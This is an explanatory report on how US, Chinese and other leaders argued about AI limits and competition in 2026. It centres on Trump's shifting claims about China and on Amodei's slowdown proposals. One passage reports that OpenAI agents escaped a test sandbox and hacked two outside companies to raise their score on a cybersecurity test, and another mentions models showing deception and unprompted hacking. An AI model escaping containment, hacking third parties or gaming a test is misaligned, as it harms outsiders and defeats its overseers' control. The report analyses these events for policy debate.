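# Government leaders on AI risk and competition with China: how claims about a rival's restraint shape policy

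## What are the leaders disagreeing about?

The leaders of the United States and China, the two leading centres of advanced artificial intelligence, spoke publicly in 2026 about whether to limit the technology. On 24 September, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the White House. Before the talks, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Xi said at the White House the same day that the two countries should ensure that AI stays "always under human control". The Los Angeles Times, in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, interpreted Trump's post as a refusal to negotiate limits and Xi's remarks as a sign of substantial concern.

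It is unclear from their words whether Trump and Xi disagreed. Trump's sentence could mean no new laws, no bargain with Xi, no deliberate slowing, or all of these. Xi named an aim but did not say who would do the controlling or what a company would have to stop doing. A government can hold that machines must stay under human control and still refuse every limit that a foreign government proposes. So Trump's account of China's position is a factual claim that needs checking. A harder question is why China's position, even if he described it correctly, would settle what the United States should do.

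Trump's post was about "Super Intelligence (SI)", by which he usually means AI in general. Earlier that week, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people.

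### What there is to limit

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to the Los Angeles Times, most observers place two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in front. But the public broadcaster KPBS notes in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that Chinese models often cost less to use and are, by some measures, just as capable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to use their best models to build the next ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Some of those researchers expect that the first company to master it will pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. That expectation explains much of the intensity of the debate, because a lead of a few months, which would matter little in an ordinary industry, might become permanent.

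Three dangers come up repeatedly. Misuse is when a person or state uses AI to do harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it. Military error is when armed forces act on a machine's mistake, as when a warning system takes an exercise for an attack and commanders have minutes to decide. Leaders need different partners to address these dangers. A company can lose control of its own model without any foreign involvement, but military error arises between states, and a telephone line between two headquarters may do more to prevent it than any rule for companies.

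The leaders' loose word for limits is "guardrails", and it covers at least four things.

Domestic rules are those a government imposes on companies within its reach. The United States had some in 2026, despite the president's rhetoric. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a license for them. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release. "Exactly where it is" therefore described a situation in which the government already intervened occasionally. In his post, Trump also named the Department of Justice as a guardrail, expecting it to watch the industry and intervene if necessary.

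Company controls are the tests, security measures and delays that a developer applies to its own models. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast capabilities improve. It could come from a law, a company's own decision or a pact among companies. An agreement between states is a set of promises governments make to each other, and it can be as modest as a duty to report accidents.

A leader can accept some of these and reject the rest. Xi could regulate Chinese companies strictly at home while refusing to sign any agreement with Washington. Trump could agree to exchange accident reports with Beijing but veto every AI bill Congress passes. Restraint, meaning not building or using a capability one could build or use, may come by any of the four routes, so a listener learns very little from the claim that a country "wants no guardrails" unless the speaker says which kind.

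### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of their cybersecurity skills. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training. Altman later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

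The damage was small and nobody was hurt, but people in the field were alarmed because no one had told the agents to attack those targets. This was a mild form of loss of control at one of the two companies with the strongest models.

A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and society may then need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop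 technical and political tools for doing so.

The request is narrower than many of its critics assumed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories do not call for a stop or a pause. They set no speed, threshold or date. They do not mention China, but "country" in their sentence about competitive pressure almost certainly means China. One of the comments thezvi collected suggests that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

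On 28 July the letter had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories were about 4% of the people LinkedIn listed as working there, and half came from Anthropic. But they included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording far too soft because the public could take a phrase such as "address emerging risks" to mean break-ins when the signatories have human extinction in mind. thezvi grants that the ambiguity was deliberate but argues that it was needed to get so many signatures. The letter is thus good evidence that senior people at the laboratories want the option of slowing down, but it reveals little about how large they think the danger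 is.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the July break-ins had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is one executive's worry. His argument about how researchers would use the extra time is stronger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models show deception and unprompted hacking, which researchers can study,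 and he argues that even a year or two would help greatly.

His plan has three steps, and each asks something of governments:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that someone independent can check whether they follow their own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, so governments would have to support it.
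3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

China complicates the plan. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", partly because Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and partly because China could then dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that, by this reasoning, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend at most eight months on caution.

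A larger lead would therefore allow more caution, which is why Amodei's proposal to slow down includes measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. These chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) adds his longer-term reasoning that a wider lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits later. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance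 for biological weapons, and perhaps eventually agree on a shared "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Beijing responded only to the part about chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering" and vicious competition. Even if one discounts the tone, Amodei's plan has a problem, because its last step needs China's consent while the measures around it are meant to keep China behind. He thinks a strong American position would persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it might as easily convince Beijing that the talks are a trap, and nobody has evidence that settles the question.

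Anthropic also has a financial interest in this debate, since it competes with Chinese developers and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a Trojan horse". The suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns Amodei's motives and doesn't change the facts about the July break-ins. He still holds both parts of his position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls for American legislation and coordination with China on safety, and also for keeping the export controls.

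### Three ways to argue from a rival

Trump and Amodei reach opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI, but both base their arguments on China. An appeal to a rival is an argument that justifies a domestic policy by what a rival state does, will do or has promised. Three versions recur in leaders' statements, and each must be judged on different evidence.

One argument is that China will not hold back, so the United States cannot either. Trump made it on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, when he called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The fact that Chinese laboratories carry on is not enough to support this argument. Falling behind must also be worse than the accident or misuse that a limit would prevent, and the limit must slow development considerably. A ban on new training runs plainly would, but a rule that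 lets outside evaluators work on site might slow it very little.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" start from almost the same premise as Trump, that no country wants to slow down alone. Trump concludes that America should not slow down, while the employees conclude that somebody should build the means for countries to slow down together. The disagreement is about whether China would behave differently under an agreement, which cannot be determined from its present conduct alone.

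In an arms race, two or more states each build up a capability because the other does. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes for its own safety makes another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Bauschard applies this to AI, arguing that Washington could see an American lead as a margin of safety while Beijing sees it as a shrinking chance to act. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed the United States was near a decisive breakthrough. If officials in both capitals say "they will not stop", each gives the other evidence for that claim. Simple models of races help show when this reasoning holds anyway.

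The argument in the post of 24 September is that China wants no limits either, so none are needed. This is partly sound, because if neither government wants a treaty, there won't be one, and time spent drafting it is wasted. But the argument doesn't apply to domestic rules or company controls. OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own test environment, for example, and China's wishes had no part in that. A danger remains even if both governments agree to leave it alone. The argument also depends on an accurate account of what China wants, and the post's account is hard to reconcile with what Xi said a few hours later.

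The argument "China has promised something, so we may rely on it" bases policy on a rival's restraint, while "China will not hold back" bases it on the lack of restraint. A leader cannot consistently apply both arguments to the same conduct, but may well use one to oppose a law and the other to praise a summit. In the week of Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. NDTV Profit noted that China's response was still unclear at that point. Public statements tend to blur the differences between a proposal, an agreement and an agreement that is kept.

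Verification, which means checking whether the other party is keeping an agreement, allows a government to rely on a promise. How much verification a promise needs depends on what it forbids and how much harm a breach would do. The United States would lose some useful information if China failed to report a minor accident, but it might lose the lead that Amodei wants it to protect if China secretly broke a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To detect that breach, someone would have to see what happens inside Chinese laboratories. Amodei doubts that governments could verify a full global pause. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing such checks now, before either side makes a promise that depends on them.

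## What has President Trump said about AI risk and China?

Between September and November 2026, President Trump publicly gave several accounts of what China wants from AI. He said that China could overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, then that it wanted to leave the technology alone, then that it had no guardrails, and finally that Xi Jinping wanted guardrails and would help set them. Trump made most of these claims off the cuff, and they are not precisely worded. But he used them to justify positions on American policy, so it matters whether they can all be true and whether he took those positions because of them.

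### Chips and trade, January 2025 to May 2026

Trump treated AI as a contest with China from the start of his second term. On 27 January 2025, a week after his inauguration, he called a cheap new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

In November 2025, Trump told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that China would not get the most advanced American AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But he also said that the United States could be "bigger, better and stronger by working with them", as Ryan General reports in *Trump again claims Xi told him China won’t act on Taiwan*.

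In the same interview, Trump repeated that Xi had assured him China would not move against Taiwan while Trump was president. Trump had first said this in August 2025, and Beijing had publicly denied it. Outsiders cannot determine who was right about a private conversation, but the denial affects how far one can trust Trump's later accounts of Xi's views on AI.

In December 2025, a questioner asked Trump about AI agreements with China and the risks to national security. He talked about rare earths and soybeans and added that he and Xi "talk about AI quite a bit", according to White House text reprinted in The Zambian Observer's *TRUMP*. In May 2026, the month of his state visit to Beijing, he used the phrase "standard guardrails". The word "standard" makes limits sound ordinary and uncontroversial, but he talked about them very differently four months later.

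### September 2026: the calls to slow down

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry needed stricter rules or should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Mint, which draws on Reuters. He didn't rule out limits ("We could put guardrails"), but he said "very negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen".

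That answer combines two independent arguments, one about rivalry and one about danger. If the winner takes everything, the country in the lead should not ease off. But someone who is sure that the disasters won't happen doesn't need to bring up China, because the United States would have no reason to slow down even without a competitor. Trump repeated both arguments throughout the autumn, and it is often hard to tell which one he was relying on.

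His "SICK conspiracy" post followed on 14 September. Around the same time, he phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express describes the call as "supposedly impromptu". Over speakerphone, Trump said that robots and AI would not take over, that "the whole thing is a hoax", and that America must beat China. He added that people who attacked AI were "playing right into the hands" of those who did not want it to happen, who might be political people but "could also be China".

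In this version, China may benefit from the campaign to slow down AI, and may even be part of it. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for tighter chip controls, since China would have little reason to back a plan meant to keep it behind.

In *Transcript*, an episode of his podcast for the left-leaning New Republic, Sargent (2026) discussed how Trump's position was undermining Republican efforts to appear concerned about AI before the midterm elections. Polling suggests the party had reason to worry. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, taken between 24 and 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In the same survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved.

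In a post on 24 September, Trump said that he and China both wanted AI left as it was, and ended, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), took him to mean that he expected the summit to produce no guardrails. His last line presents the department as people's protection if nothing changes, but the department has no authority over laboratories in China, and Trump did not say what China's guardrail was.

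On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said, "I would rather not integrate", which sounds like reluctance to tie American AI to China's. The two governments nevertheless agreed that week to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September, Trump said that working with Xi on AI would hurt American companies.

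This last claim is hard to reconcile with the post of five days earlier. If both governments wanted to leave AI as it was, an understanding between them would not have harmed American companies. Trump's worry makes sense if Xi was asking for limits after all, or if working together meant sharing technology. On the same day, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits. He could therefore accept outside checks on American companies, as long as they were voluntary and Washington did not have to negotiate them with Beijing.

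### November 2026: from "no guardrails" to "joint guardrails"

On 6 November, three days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Ross Douthat interviewed Trump at the White House for 60 Minutes and found him "in a surprisingly reflective mood", according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). CBS broadcast the interview that weekend.

Douthat asked why Trump was not worried about the disasters that AI's builders describe. Trump answered that the risk "can be managed", and that the Department of Justice would manage it. He called himself "an AI bull" because Xi was "all-in" on the technology. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said, and that would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage". He put China one year behind and said, "China has no guardrails, by the way." Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes this part of the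 CBS interview at length. In a minor slip that shows how loosely he was speaking, Trump also said that Xi had "left here two weeks ago", although the state visit was six weeks in the past.

Douthat objected that China has a guardrail because it is a totalitarian state, where whatever Xi says goes. Trump seemed to accept the point and compared his own power with Xi's: "With me, it's pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong." Yet if Xi can stop a Chinese company simply by ordering it to, China has a very effective way to limit AI, whether or not it has used it. Trump's claim must then mean that China lacks a certain kind of rule, which he did not specify. The section on Chinese policy covers whether China has such rules.

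Douthat also pressed Trump to choose between his two arguments, that the race with China justified accepting the danger and that the danger wasn't real. Trump said the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claimed. So even at his most hawkish about China, he based his case at least partly on the danger being small.

In the same interview he softened his position on limits. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". He was also open to working with Democrats on them. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and that it was unclear how far his new openness went.

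Trump travelled to Shenzhen later that month for the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, and gave a live interview there to Fox News' Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham (Roll Call, *Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham of Fox News Interview Donald Trump*, 2026). According to the Reuters report in The Standard, he said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. In that round of interviews, with NBC as well as Fox, he described the guardrails the two leaders favoured as minimal and conceded that they "didn't get into definitions".

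In his speech to the other APEC leaders on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but warned that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Trump was therefore willing to sign international AI agreements that strengthened the American side, but he rejected those that might restrain it.

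Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further than he had in any of the interviews. He said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, notes that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026*, from tierneyrealnewsnetwork (2026), a newsletter sympathetic to Trump, also lists an agreement with Xi on guardrails in its summary and says the United States is ahead and China second.

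At that press conference Trump also said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it none. But he saw a drawback to selling none: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." In September he had used the argument that China will not hold back to oppose slowing American companies down. Here he applied it to trade, as a reason to keep supplying Chinese companies. The same argument can be used against almost any restriction, because a restriction looks futile to someone who assumes that the rival will get the technology anyway.

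### What the statements have in common

The table sets out Trump's main statements, using the three kinds of appeal to a rival from the previous section.

| Date | Claim about China | Conclusion for the United States | Kind of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | It is a competitor, though one worth working with | Keep the most advanced chips | China will not hold back (implied) |
| 13 September 2026 | It is behind, and "whoever wins AI wins" | Keep the lead; the feared disasters won't happen | China will not hold back |
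| 14 September | It could overtake America during a slowdown | Do not slow down | China will not hold back |
| Mid-September (All-In call) | It may benefit from criticism of AI | Ignore the warnings, which are "a hoax" | China will not hold back, plus a charge against the critics |
| 24 September | It also wants AI left as it is | No new limits; the Justice Department is enough | China wants no limits either |
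| 29 September | Working with Xi would hurt American companies | Avoid joint work on AI | None of the three; an argument about cost |
| 6 November (60 Minutes) | It is "all-in", a year behind and without guardrails | Accept only limits that preserve the lead | China will not hold back |
| 19 November (interviews) | Xi wants reasonable, minimal rules | Work on such rules with him | China wants limits too |
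| 19 November (APEC speech) | None quoted | Oppose "globalist regulation" | None |
| 20 November | Xi has agreed to "joint guardrails" | Set them together | China has promised something |

The statements of 24 September and 6 November can both be true, since a country without guardrails may well not want any. The interviews of 19 November are harder to reconcile with them. If Xi wanted safety rules by then, either he had changed his mind in eight weeks or Trump had misdescribed his views in September.

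Xi's own words favour the second possibility. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, and the Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same wording that day. Beijing may not mean what it says, and human control is a vague aim. But its public position barely changed while Trump's description of it went from "no change" to "no guardrails" to "reasonable rules".

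### Why the account kept changing

Some of Trump's apparent contradictions arise because he used "guardrails" to mean different things. On 24 September he meant prosecutors. In the 60 Minutes interview he seems to have meant regulations that might slow companies down, and in Shenzhen he meant an understanding between two presidents. Even the two messages of 19 November are compatible, because a private bargain with Xi is not "globalist regulation", which suggests an international body with authority over American companies. Trump came close to admitting the ambiguity when he said that he and Xi "didn't get into definitions".

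Trump's claim on 24 September that China wanted to leave AI exactly where it was still conflicts with a wish for even minimal new rules, however "guardrails" is defined. His APEC speech also went further than rejecting world government. He opposed "anything to control" the technology, which on an ordinary reading would include joint guardrails with Xi.

Trump may have been bargaining, ruling out guardrails before the talks so that he could get something for agreeing to them later. The timing partly fits. He dismissed guardrails on the morning of the September summit, and the two governments then agreed on a safety channel. In early November he complained that China had no guardrails, and two weeks later he announced that he and Xi would make some. But a negotiator using this tactic should have asked for something in return, and no report of the November talks mentions such a demand. By 20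 November he had publicly conceded the principle while the contents were still undecided. He also didn't soften steadily after the September talks. He made his remarks about brakes and about harm to American companies after he had met Xi, when a negotiator who had just won something would normally praise the deal. He may, however, have already been preparing for Shenzhen.

It may also be that Trump settled on his conclusion first and then used whatever claim about China suited it. The record from 13 September to early November supports this well. Throughout those weeks he opposed any limit that might slow American companies, but his reasons changed. He cited China's ambition, then its agreement with him, then its lack of guardrails. This makes it reasonable to suspect that his position did not depend on any of these claims. His view that the danger was a hoax, or at least exaggerated, would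 have led him to the same conclusion without any claim about China.

Trump's conclusion changed in November, before he had any reason to think that Xi would match an American limit. On 6 November he said that he did not mind guardrails, in the same interview in which he said that China had none. He did not say that Xi wanted rules as well until two weeks later. What had changed by 6 November was the situation at home. His party had just suffered a heavy defeat, Democrats were about to control Congress, and most Americans disliked his handling of AI. Technology outages in the United States were also multiplying, and NPR links them to his decision to replace the White House's cyber director.

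So Trump's willingness to consider limits came before the claim about China that would have justified it. This is fairly strong evidence that information about China didn't drive his position, although it doesn't show that he was insincere. He may have come to take the danger more seriously. He had gone from "things that won't happen" in September to "bad elements" and "too super" in November, and the outages alone could have made him reconsider. If so, China still did little to change his mind. The meeting with Xi probably explains why the guardrails became "joint", and perhaps why he felt able to announce them.

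On 1 December the commentator Bill O'Reilly offered a simpler explanation, according to IBTimes UK. He said Trump fears China more than AI because he believes China would "weaponize it and dominate the world". O'Reilly admitted that he did not fully understand why Trump worried so little about the technology itself. He also said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump believes every domestic limit helps China. O'Reilly is a friend of Trump's, and his impressions do not commit the president to any position.

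### The case at its strongest

Trump could still be right about policy even if he argued for it carelessly, and his statements contain the parts of a serious case.

The argument assumes that advanced AI will bring its owner great economic and military power, and that the United States has a lead of about a year, which it could easily lose. An American law binds only companies within America's reach, so each month it delays them is a month's gain for their Chinese competitors. Enough delay could put the United States in the "deep second position" that Trump described. An international agreement would spread the burden evenly only if someone could check that China was keeping it. Without such checks, countries that complied would lose ground to those that signed but did not comply. Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" can be read as a crude version of this worry.

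The Department of Justice then deals with actual harm, so legislators do not have to guess in advance which models will prove dangerous, and companies whose products hurt nobody lose no time on paperwork. Executives also have a personal reason to be careful, since a large company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. Trump told Douthat that someone had reported the head of a big AI company for "doing something bad with AI", and that officials called the man and said, "Get ready to go to jail." Trump would not name him but said he "totally" changed his conduct.

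Trump's point about the lead is his most persuasive, but it proves less than he wanted. If China is a year behind, a rule that delays American companies by a few weeks will not put them in second place, let alone deep second. A one-year lead may make a long pause look reckless, but it leaves time for a modest safety requirement. Whether a rule is worthwhile depends on how much delay it causes and how much harm it prevents, and Trump estimated neither. The lead could be shorter than he thinks. If AI begins to improve itself very fast, a few weeks could also matter enormously, but the danger of losing control, which he had dismissed as a hoax, would grow as well.

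The argument about one-sided burdens is also weak because Trump's own guardrail, the threat of prosecution, burdens only one side. American prosecutors can frighten an executive in San Francisco but not his competitor in Beijing. Trump evidently accepts that burden because it prevents harm without much loss of speed. He therefore has no objection in principle to limits that China does not share, only to those that slow development too much. One can estimate how much a particular rule would slow development without knowing anything about Xi's intentions.

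Prosecution also works best against people who mean to do wrong. In the July break-ins, nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack outside companies. Criminal law on hacking depends heavily on intent, so it is hard to say whom a prosecutor would have charged. And prosecutors normally act after the damage is done, which is acceptable for fraud but much less so for a biological weapon. In the story Trump told Douthat, officials stepped in early because somebody had tipped them off. But they acted by private threat, so other companies could not learn from it what the government forbids. Trump also said that "very brilliant people" were watching every one of the companies. If that is true, his administration already practises a form of close supervision, and the dispute with Amodei is partly about whether that supervision should follow published rules.

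### How his cabinet makes the argument

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the administration's main negotiator with Beijing on AI, and his position is narrower than the president's. The Los Angeles Times describes a team divided over how far to regulate the technology, with Bessent arguing for caution and modest, voluntary guardrails. In the week of the September summit, he said that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats" with China, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the threats are imaginary.

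After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should take part in any military decision involving SI and that the technology should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the claim appeared in none of the written statements issued after the talks. The section on agreements examines the claim's standing. The limit Bessent described would avoid the problem of one-sided burdens because it would apply to both armed forces and leave American companies free to develop their models as fast as they like.

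Bessent also told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. NPR counts him among the more hawkish cabinet members on this question, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling them. Bessent thus wants both to keep China behind and to negotiate with it, which is closer to Amodei's plan than to Trump's post of 24 September. But Bessent prefers voluntary measures to the laws Amodei wants.

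In his January 2026 AI strategy for the armed forces, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose behaviour does not fully match what their makers intend. He was weighing the danger that the systems might misbehave against the danger of falling behind, a comparison Trump avoided when Douthat asked him to make it. But Hegseth's judgment concerns a force preparing for war against a capable enemy, and it doesn't follow that a company testing a new model in peacetime should strike the same balance. His judgment would be a poor guide even for the armed forces if the most likely accident were an AI error that started the war.

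## Do other heads of government argue the same way?

Few other heads of government argue this way. Among leaders outside the United States and China, Russia's Vladimir Putin has come closest to Trump's claim that limits are pointless because a rival will carry on, though Putin was referring to the West. Others accept that a race is under way and want oversight because of it. Several worry less about losing the race than about depending on the winner, which at present would mean depending largely on American companies.

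| Leader | Rival named | Use made of the rival | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | The West in 2023, no state in November 2026 | In 2023, others will not hold back | Russian models, under Russian rules |
| Emmanuel Macron, president of France | "A handful of private actors" | The race has begun, so France must take part | Computing power and models in every region, plus independent audits |
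| Andy Burnham, prime minister of Britain | None | None | One set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| Alexander Stubb, president of Finland | The United States and China, as each other's rivals | Both would gain from limits | Mandatory testing and an international institution |
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president of Brazil | Large technology companies | They are racing without ethical limits | Regulation of those companies |

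### The Paris summit of February 2025

Some of these differences were already visible at the AI Action Summit, which Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, and 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance complained at the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*.

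Olson guessed that the American refusal was "likely due to increasing paranoia about China", because DeepSeek's cheap model had reached the top of the app charts a month earlier. But Vance's complaint about regulation doesn't depend on China, since a rule that destroys a useful industry would be bad even if no other country had one.

A spokesperson for the British government, then led by Keir Starmer, said that the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". That complaint was almost the opposite of Vance's fear that governments would regulate too much.

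The two refusals are weak evidence of how either government would treat a serious agreement, because the Paris statement committed its signatories to so little. At earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, large AI companies had promised to test their systems with a new network of national safety institutes. The Paris statement was 799 words long, mostly about economic opportunity, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, told Olson that the summit should have turned those voluntary promises into requirements.

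### Putin on the futility of bans

In November 2023 Putin said that banning AI was "simply impossible" because "if we ban something, it will develop elsewhere." Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* reports that he wanted to expand Russian research on large language models, though he acknowledged that safeguards were necessary. Trump makes the same appeal, except that the rival he names is China rather than the West.

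He returned to the subject on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a conference run by the Russian bank Sber. He again said it was impossible to block the technology, but he did not mention a rival state in any of the remarks collected in *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state news agency TASS. He talked instead about employees and officials who use AI tools, some of them foreign, without their organisations' approval, and said no ban could stop that any longer.

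Putin may well be right about office workers. But frontier development requires what he described in the same speech as giant computing centres and "huge new investments", and a government can regulate computing centres far more easily than office workers' use of chatbots.

Putin also withdrew his own famous claim. Interfax's *Президент предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ в России* quotes him recalling that, almost ten years earlier, he had said the country that led in AI would be master of the world. He said the situation had since changed radically, and that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. Two months before Putin spoke, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins".

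Putin's reasons deserve some weight. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports his argument that a country leads by reorganising its economy and administration around AI. He also argued that frontier models keep getting more expensive while their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", which puts the banks that finance them at risk. If most of the benefit comes from using AI well, a country may lose little by coming second in building frontier models.

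But this view is also convenient for a leader whose country is behind. Citing The Moscow Times, iDNES.cz's *Zahraniční AI by mohla vnutit Rusům cizí hodnoty, obává se Putin* reports that Russian companies are critically short of computing power and that even the leading Russian assistants draw on Western and Chinese models. Rosneft, an oil company with close ties to the Kremlin, called it technically unfeasible to require that only Russian companies develop and train the models. A week before the conference, Putin had told journalists in Shenzhen that Russian developers could compete internationally, as Argumenty i Fakty's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* reports.

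His most specific fears in November were about dependence on other countries: that someone abroad might press a "button" and everything in Russia would stop working, that a foreign supplier might secretly use its software for its own ends, or that a model trained on foreign values might pass them on to millions of Russian users. He therefore wanted "sovereign" Russian models, more data centres and new nuclear plants to power them. He does not oppose all rules, since he also insisted that Russia set the safety requirements for its own models. He took some of the dangers seriously, and mentioned that specialists called October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks using AI.

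### France and Britain

Macron argues for both joining the AI race and regulating AI. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he acknowledged that a global race to develop frontier models had begun and said that France intended to take part. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models. He also said that governments must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report from the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

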